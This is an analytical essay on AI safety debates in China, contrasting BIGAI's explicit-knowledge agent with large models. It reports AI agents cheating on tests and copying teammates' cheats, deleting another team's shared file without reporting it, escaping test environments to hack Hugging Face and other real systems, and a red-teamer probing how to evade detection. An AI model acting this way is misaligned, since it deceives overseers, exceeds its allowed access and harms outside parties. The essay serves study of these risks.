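Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from looking up answers on the web toward probing the test's infrastructure.

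Models can learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed moved to a new problem, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Most agents that saw a cheat labelled "rejected" copied it anyway.

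The widest comparison comes from the security startup Gray Swan. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not file a report. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

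| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If a household robot did 20 chores a day and cheated at these rates, it would cheat about once every six days with the best model and more than twelve times a day with the worst. Both rates are too high for someone who depends on the robot for his pills.

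But all the models in the table are large models, and the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Among Google's models, the gap was almost eightfold. So being a large model doesn't determine how often a system cheats, and much of the difference probably comes from how developers train each model. This counts against the claim that large models are unsafe by nature, but it also means a buyer can't tell from the type of system which rate to expect.

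### When the tests reached real computers

Some failures have affected people outside the laboratory. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses the incident. Painter is president of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities.

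Something similar happened when Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

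Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. An explicit agent with the entry "this network is simulated" in its memory could have made the same attack by following a valid plan. Engineers would have found the false entry quickly, but only after the attack.

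The false instruction doesn't excuse everything the models did. In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The robot that locks the study has the second fault because of its explicit values.

In its follow-up, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The company found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This suggests that records of what a large model did can be inspected on a very large scale even when its reasons can't, although the reviewer here was itself a large model.

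### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. Its separate claims include that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the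 report. Anthropic had a right of veto, which it did not use.

METR had studied the same question more directly earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one part of the work, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was a hostile Claude and looking for ways to start an unauthorized deployment without getting caught. The models of the time were not good enough at some of the necessary steps to do much damage.

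This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### A comparison nobody has made

None of this shows that an explicit design would do better. To show that, researchers would have to give an explicit agent and a large model the same tasks and compare how often each does harm, cheats or resists correction. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Gray Swan's tracker covers large models. BIGAI's trial of ValuePlanner isn't such a test either, because all the agents in it relied on language models and the scores did not measure safety.

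A fair test could use the old man's flat. Researchers would give both robots the same body and chores, and match them on how many chores they completed. They would then add situations that neither design team had seen, such as a visitor's oxygen tank, and have the owner reach for the off switch at inconvenient moments. To test whether readability helps, they could plant a fault in each robot, such as valuing tidiness too highly, and time how long auditors took to find it.

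If the explicit robot never cheated in 125 independent runs, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it cheats less than 0.8 percent of the time, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, would take about 375 runs without a single case.

### Harmless, or not yet able to do harm

Tongtong has no comparable history of break-ins and blackmail, but BIGAI rates her at a small child's level, and in her simulated home she can't break a real vase or reach a real computer network. A large model with a small child's abilities would not have hacked Hugging Face either, so her record doesn't show that her design is safer.

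Differences in ability can make the more dangerous of two systems look safer in tests. Suppose an explicit robot has no knowledge of locks, but with that knowledge would lock the study in 5 percent of the cases where this helped its plan. A robot with a large model can already work the lock and does so in 1 percent of such cases. After a year of tests, the explicit robot has a perfect record and the other has a few incidents. Once the explicit robot learns about locks, it will lock the study five times as often as the other robot in such cases.

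Large models have also been tested more. Gray Swan's public competitions alone have produced 8.5 million conversations in which people tried to make models misbehave. The list of known faults in large models is longer partly because so many people have looked for them. If thousands of outsiders spent a month trying to make Tongtong hurt someone in her simulated home, they might find more faults in her too.

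Even before general AI exists, BIGAI could begin to test whether an agent is harmless because of its design or only because it can do little. Each time it widened an agent's permissions, as Zhu proposed to Russell, the institute could repeat the same safety tests on the agent and on a large model of similar ability, and publish both sets of results. If the explicit agent's rate of harm stayed low as it learned about locks, chargers and off switches, while the large model's rose, Zhu would have the evidence his argument now lacks.

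## What the proponents say about losing control and when general AI will arrive

BIGAI has more reason to run such tests if its director, Zhu, thinks people could lose control of an AI system. In public, though, he has mostly argued that large models are overrated. Listeners may find this reassuring, because a technology that is weaker than its makers claim also sounds less dangerous.

But some critics think that large models, though they will never become general AI, are dangerous because they are unreliable. Lacking an ability makes a system safer only against harms that require that ability. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did not need physical skills such as loading a dishwasher. Under Zhu's definition, general AI must also choose its own tasks, so a program that could break into any hospital network on request would not count as general AI if it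 always waited for the request.

We can make the narrower inference that a large model can't cause a disaster that requires an ability it lacks. METR's reviewers reasoned roughly this way when they attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to the models' limited abilities. Anyone who relies on this inference has to name the missing ability and keep checking that the model lacks it.

### Zhu on money, narratives and control

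In the January 2025 interview that CSET translated, Zhu describes the race to general AI as a struggle over who controls the narrative. He says the American story about data, chips and computing power has pushed up the share prices of American technology companies and drawn international capital to the United States. Elsewhere, he says, it has created a "confidence gap" that makes companies invest cautiously and innovate more slowly. He also says the "Battle of the Hundred Models", the rush of Chinese companies into large models in 2023, wasted resources on quick copies and produced no real advance.

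The article mentions safety only once, where it claims that the Tong Test "offers proactive solutions for addressing AI safety and governance challenges". It doesn't explain what these solutions are. The test involves observing what an agent does in a room, so it might reveal bad values, but it could not stop an agent that had them.

Zhu repeated the message two months later at a technology forum in Beijing. The Guardian's profile of him, *'I have to do it'* (2025), reports that he told the audience the Chinese media, the public and government agencies had been sold a false "Silicon Valley narrative". He said a misguided approach, not a shortage of computing power, was holding AI back. In March 2026 he told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that most people at companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reprints these remarks. That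 July, he gave his warning about "faith in Musk" at the World AI Conference.

In the January interview and the CGTN remarks, Zhu neither calls large models harmless nor asks whether people could lose control of one. His most direct statements about control are his 2023 reply to Stuart Russell, which described a cage and gradually widening permissions, and his 2025 promise of "a solution to AGI safety". Both concern the kind of agent he wants to build. He seems to regard control as a problem for general AI and to think large models will never be general AI, so the question of controlling them hardly arises for him.

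At a panel in early 2023, according to The Guardian, Zhu said that large language models fall short of general AI because they don't "have the ability to understand or align with human values". He meant this as a reason not to be impressed by the models, but a safety researcher would take it as a warning, because companies were about to put them to uses ranging from search engines to weapons planning.

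So Zhu plays down the danger from scaled models, mainly by leaving it out. His claim that the boom is a story told for money and national advantage doesn't address that danger, because people can have selfish reasons for saying something true. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, accepts much of Zhu's account, arguing that countries and companies define AI risk to suit themselves. For example, talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. But Dong also writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and that technical research and practical safeguards are needed however people define the risks.

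The same suspicion would apply to Zhu. Two people close to him told The Guardian that Chinese sources had offered him several hundred million dollars for research since 2020, and a former student said officials "really like how he frames things". This doesn't make him wrong about large models, just as American companies' profits don't make warnings about their products wrong.

American money and power also poorly explain some of the warnings. Zeng Yi, for example, works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, rejects the large-model approach, and has asked for the work to stop.

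### Zeng Yi: no real intelligence, and dangerous anyway

In March 2023, Zeng signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. When Shen Qiusha of the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* asked him about it that May, he described large models as information processing that only looks intelligent. In his view, a chatbot that responds to "I'm unhappy" by asking how it can cheer the user up has only linked one piece of text to another, even though it seems to understand the feeling. It has no concept of "I", so it can't tell itself from others or put itself in their place.

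Nearly all of this is consistent with Zhu's views. But Zeng thought a pause was necessary because companies were rushing to build large models and few of them explained how they would guard against the risks. He said such models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He thought a six-month pause wouldn't be long enough but would be much better than no preparation.

That June, he explained how the two views fit together in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, an article from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. In the long term, he wrote, a superintelligence might compete with people for resources and see them as people see ants. But he considered the short-term dangers, which don't require general AI, more pressing. Current AI makes errors that people can't predict, and it doesn't understand what a human being or death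 is. If one of its operations threatened human survival, the system wouldn't recognize the threat, and people might not notice in time. AI could also inflame hostility between people or control lethal weapons.

According to this argument, large models are dangerous partly because they lack understanding. Suppose the old man's robot hands out his medicine without understanding what an overdose is. To the robot, a dose ten times too large would be the same kind of mistake as ordering ten cartons of milk instead of one.

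The argument is more convincing about present AI's ability to kill someone than about its ability to kill everyone. An error threatens human survival only if people have connected the system to something powerful enough, such as nuclear weapons, or if the same error spreads very widely. The emphasis on real understanding is also doubtful. A robot can protect the old man without understanding death if it reliably predicts what an overdose does and avoids it, and it could still lock him out of his study even if it understood death perfectly. Neither objection refutes Zeng's main point, because neither shows that a system is safe just because it isn't general AI.

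MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects several of Zeng's later warnings. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for Chinese support, but Zeng's signatures and speeches are public. He signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, he said that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". A later edition by MIRI lists him among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025.

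In February 2026, China Daily published excerpts from his interview with a commentator for the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*. He distinguished unreliability from loss of control. He said developers can deal with problems such as leaked data and disinformation through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation. Superintelligence worried him more, because its abilities could turn even a small difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. He thought it better "to slow down a bit" than to end up in an irreversible situation.

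Two months later, the American senator Bernie Sanders invited Zeng to a discussion on Capitol Hill. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. Zeng repeated his support for stopping superintelligence and said that there was no scientific evidence that it could be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do so. He also thought people's mistaken belief that present AI has feelings and real understanding could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence.

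Sanders asked how AI could escape human control. Zeng said it depended on whether people hand decisions over to AI and whether they can still tell when and how to step in. With older AI and the first language models, a person decided what to do with each output. Newer systems process information so fast that people may not spot a danger in time, and the systems' behaviour is hard to judge even when someone is watching.

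This account is useful because it applies to any design. A robot that clears the table without asking has taken over the decision, whether it runs on explicit knowledge or a large model. The explicit design's readable plan helps with Zeng's other condition if someone can read it before the robot acts.

Zeng then argued that a provably safe AI may be impossible, citing the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their results don't show this. Turing showed that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and a similar limit applies to most questions about what programs do. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, as they did for the helicopter software in the HACMS project. Zeng's practical advice, which doesn't depend on Gödel, is that developers should make AI as safe as they can before they make it more powerful, since nobody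 can promise perfect safety.

He told the same audience that he objected to the present design of powerful AI, not to powerful AI itself, and that he hoped a scientific breakthrough would produce a "super altruistic" kind. He and Zhu both think a different design would be safer, but only he wants people to stop building superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe.

### Zhang Bo: losing control of simple machines

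Zhang Bo was worried about losing control of AI before ChatGPT came out. Cui (2022), in *Experts*, reported his speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2022. He said people used to think machines would become a threat only when their intelligence came close to that of humans, but "we've started to lose control sooner than expected". He called for measures to stop systems from "going rogue" and for close monitoring during development.

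Zhang's examples were mostly of other problems, such as biased or false output, faked videos, and systems that behave destructively when somebody attacks them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that he considered fraud with faked videos a serious present danger but dismissed the idea that people might misuse AI to create weapons. When he says people have "lost control", he often means that a network's output is not what its developers wanted. That is a real fault, but the developers can still switch the network off.

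Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control", which helps to explain the confusion. Authors usually treat it as the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of their definition of control counts as losing it. "Out of control" can therefore describe both a classifier that mistakes a mountain for a dog and an agent that disables its own off switch.

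The clearest example of the view that the danger is only unreliability comes from RealAI, where Zhang Bo is chief scientist. In May 2023, Zhang Weiqiang, who ran the company's institute for AI governance, told *Wen Hui Bao* that large models still belonged to second-generation AI and that even their developers couldn't predict exactly what they would produce. He said people should see a model's fabrications as a technical defect, not as a sign of self-awareness. As an example of such defects, he said RealAI had recently disabled Meta's image model SAM by adding a few specially altered images. Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang also based their 2020 technical case for third-generation AI largely on images that mislead models and on unexplained decisions.

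This view is sensible for invented facts, and it also suits a company that sells protection against technical defects. But it leaves out a model that works as intended except for its goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test and were good at it, and more reliable agents might have found the answers sooner.

Zhang Bo worries about loss of control as well as unreliability. Logogram reports his view that people will lose control of machines that become more intelligent than humans, and that they should restrict such machines. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram suggests that he may mean something like coherent long-term goals and the ability to plan for them. If so, he shares the fear of Western researchers who worry about power-seeking. If he means consciousness in the ordinary sense, he has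 tied the danger to consciousness even though an agent doesn't need it to resist shutdown.

Zhang has also said that people who want intelligent machines "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and have to give them some freedom and initiative. That is in tension with the promise of third-generation AI, which is supposed to be both more intelligent and more controllable than earlier AI. If he is right, adding readable knowledge to a network may make it easier to explain without making it easier to control.

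### The wrong road or a long one

Someone who believes that scaling won't produce general AI may still expect another approach to produce it soon.

The Guardian reports that Zhu believes large language models will never have the resourcefulness, the physical and social intuition, or the grasp of cause and effect that he requires of general AI. But he seems to consider general AI urgent, and he asked the state to treat it like a nuclear weapons programme. He also suggests that a first example already exists, calling Tongtong "really the first AGI agent" in remarks that Geopolitechs reprints.

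Zhu described her progress to CGTN as a series of increasingly large worlds. She started at a table with some toys. BIGAI then gave her a room to move around in, and later a three-bedroom apartment with parents, grandparents and a younger brother. She went on to a kindergarten, and by 2026 she lived in a simulated town, where her tasks included working out who was responsible for an incident involving a cat. This resembles the gradual widening that Zhu proposed to Russell as a safety measure, though here he presents it as a way for her to learn. He doesn't mention any checks she must pass before moving to a larger world.

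BIGAI assigns ages to these stages. It said in 2024 that the first version of Tongtong had the abilities of a child of three or four, and in March 2025 that version 2.0 had those of a child of five or six. The Guardian describes a demonstration in which she stood on a cushion to reach a remote control on a high shelf, and seemed to avoid places that another agent had already searched for a toy. If she kept gaining two years of development in about one year, she would reach 18 by the middle of 2031, though BIGAI has not forecast this. The ages are BIGAI's own assessment, and the step from six to eight may be harder than the step from four to six. Still, the claimed pace doesn't suggest that general AI is far off.

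Zhu, Zeng and Zhang Bo do not give a year for adult-level general AI in any of the statements described here. Zeng talks about "long-term" AI, and Zhang about what will happen "if" machines surpass people. Zeng mentions decades only once, in his speech to the Security Council, where he discusses how long it may take to give a superintelligence reasons to protect people.

Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report a Chinese survey that included a question about when strong AI would arrive. The survey had 1,032 valid responses, and "strong AI" covered both human-level AI and superintelligence. More than three quarters of the AI researchers and developers thought strong AI could be achieved, and the other groups gave similar answers. Across the whole survey, 77 percent thought people should develop it and 68 percent thought it would pose a risk to human existence,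 so many respondents must have believed both.

Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years. The most popular date was 2050, followed by "after 2120". In total, 89.08 percent chose some date, including 2050, and so expected strong AI eventually. According to the survey's summary, around 90 percent found a date after 2120 "even more promising", but this misreads the total as the share who chose that answer.

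Respondents answered between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release and before large models became famous, so their answers should not be read as a current forecast. The researchers distributed the questionnaire partly through their own contacts on WeChat, so the sample doesn't represent Chinese scientists, let alone the public.

The researchers asked the 63 respondents with academic honours to choose the most advanced animal an autonomous AI could match by 2030. About 21 percent chose the fruit fly and 16 percent the rat. Only 4.8 percent, about three people, chose a human. The question reflects an assumption that AI will match worms first, then flies, rats and humans, coping better with its surroundings at each step. Large models didn't develop in that order, since they passed law exams before anyone had built a robot that could be trusted alone in a kitchen.

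The actual dates come from Chinese scientists outside the three programs. According to Logogram, Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has predicted general AI around 2045 since at least 2015, when he expected it to come from hardware that imitates the brain. In 2024 he still put it about 20 years away. He also signed the 2023 pause letter, though he later argued for strengthening safeguards rather than limiting AI's capabilities.

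Ya-Qin Zhang, by contrast, believes in large models. In remarks published in 2024 by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), he said that ChatGPT had shown the way toward general AI, but that it might take "ten or even twenty years" to get there, which would be between about 2034 and 2044. He still compared the possible risk from large models to that of nuclear weapons and pandemics, and wanted developers of the most advanced ones to spend 10 percent of their investment on studying AI's risks. He also wanted governments to be able to shut down any system that crossed certain red lines, along with all its copies.

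People's views on scaling don't indicate how long there is to prepare for general AI. A believer in large models can expect it in twenty years, while a critic of them says the first example already exists in a simulated town in Beijing.

### What large models could not do in 2023

Predictions about large models can at least be checked. BIGAI made its case in July 2023 in *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023), which compared language models to the brain in a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The brain floats in a tank while a computer feeds it false experiences. It can talk fluently about trees, but Putnam argued that its word "tree" doesn't refer to real trees, because it has never had contact with them. Ma and colleagues thought language models were in the same position because developers build them from statistics about text, which leaves their output "confined within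 the training data" and their words unconnected to the world.

Much of the evidence came from mathematics. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam but solved only about a fifth of the mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. On the hardest level of a standard set of school competition problems, the best of four methods got 45 percent right. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 had memorized exam material without learning to reason.

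Ma and colleagues also examined one problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the task is to find every function with a certain property. GPT-4 gave the correct answer, f(x) = 1/x. But its proof relied on the function being continuous, which isn't given in the problem, and on two quantities being equal because two equations looked alike. They judged the proof completely wrong. Other researchers had recently praised GPT-4 for solving a simplified version of the same problem.

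They were right about GPT-4's faults, but they blamed them on how such models are built, and by the end of 2026 that explanation had failed for mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the level saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

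Two months later, a large model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, and has said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the proof can't have been in the training data.

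Zhu could fairly reply that large models got better at mathematics once developers started doing what BIGAI had recommended. Ma and colleagues also argued that knowledge comes from repeated trial and error and not only from passive reading. Since then, developers have trained models by having them attempt large numbers of problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. But the systems that improved are still enormous neural networks without a cognitive architecture or an explicit list of values. If trial and error was what large models lacked, developers have been able to add it to them.

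The claim about contact with the physical world is harder to settle. Proving theorems in Lean doesn't require a model to perceive or act on the physical world, so a model could do it well and still throw away the old man's pill box. Ma and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 talk to each other about the hot weather, and within a few turns the copies did little but thank each other. This is only weak evidence for the claim, because two polite strangers might have done much the same.

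Paid work is a broader test than mathematics, although most of it still takes place on a screen. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, 13 months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about 16 times as high. For this kind of work, progress sped up soon after The Guardian wrote in September 2025 that AI progress had slowed that year and that new releases had disappointed.

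The sceptics are partly right, however. Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of a professional on nearly three projects in five. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own office and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

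These failures support Zhu's claim that large models are not general AI, at least for now. A system that matched people across most cognitive tasks would presumably have passed at least one of Epoch AI's tasks. The failures don't support his claim that large models never will be general AI. A similar list of failures in mathematics would have been accurate in 2023.

Zhu has misjudged neural networks before. His former supervisor at Harvard, the mathematician David Mumford, visited him in Beijing in 2023 and urged him to set up a big deep learning team. Mumford told The Guardian that Zhu had been slow to recognise how much deep learning was achieving, and called this a major mistake. Zhu has since let his students use transformers for some tasks. He told the newspaper that he doesn't reject such methods and that "they have their place". He may still be right about their limits, but his past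 judgements are not a good reason to think so.

### How distant is the danger?

People who want reassurance from Zhu's position could argue that only general AI could escape human control and that large models will never become general AI, so there is no hurry to control them. Zhu doesn't make this argument himself, but it would explain why he talks so much about what large models can't do and so little about what they might do.

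The argument's first step is wrong for the reason Zeng gave in 2023, which the break-ins of 2026 made more concrete. Those incidents fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but they happened before any model could meet Epoch AI's standard for its staff. It would therefore have been too late to start worrying about control only once general AI arrived.

A model that does office work poorly could still be an effective attacker. An analyst has to get a report right the first time, while someone trying to break into a network can often keep trying. If an agent succeeds in only 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Averages like Epoch AI's measure how useful a model would be in an office, but they are a poor guide to how much damage it could do.

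The weaknesses that Epoch AI found could still offer some protection, because a plan to evade human control for months would probably require new ideas when the first ones failed and a sense of which facts matter most. But that protection would last only until models improve. In mathematics, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest level rose from about 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months. Nobody can predict from this gain when a model will learn to pick out the main finding of a report, but it makes "not for decades" hard to defend as a planning assumption.

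Zhu's own success would also bring the danger closer. If Tongtong really is the first general AI and keeps gaining two years of ability each year, people will soon have to control an agent that picks its own tasks. BIGAI would then need an answer to Russell's question even if large models stopped improving.

Even the longer forecasts leave little time if the safety work is slow. Zeng told the Security Council that it might take decades to give a superintelligence practical reasons to protect people. Ya-Qin Zhang's shorter estimate is that general AI will arrive in about 2034.
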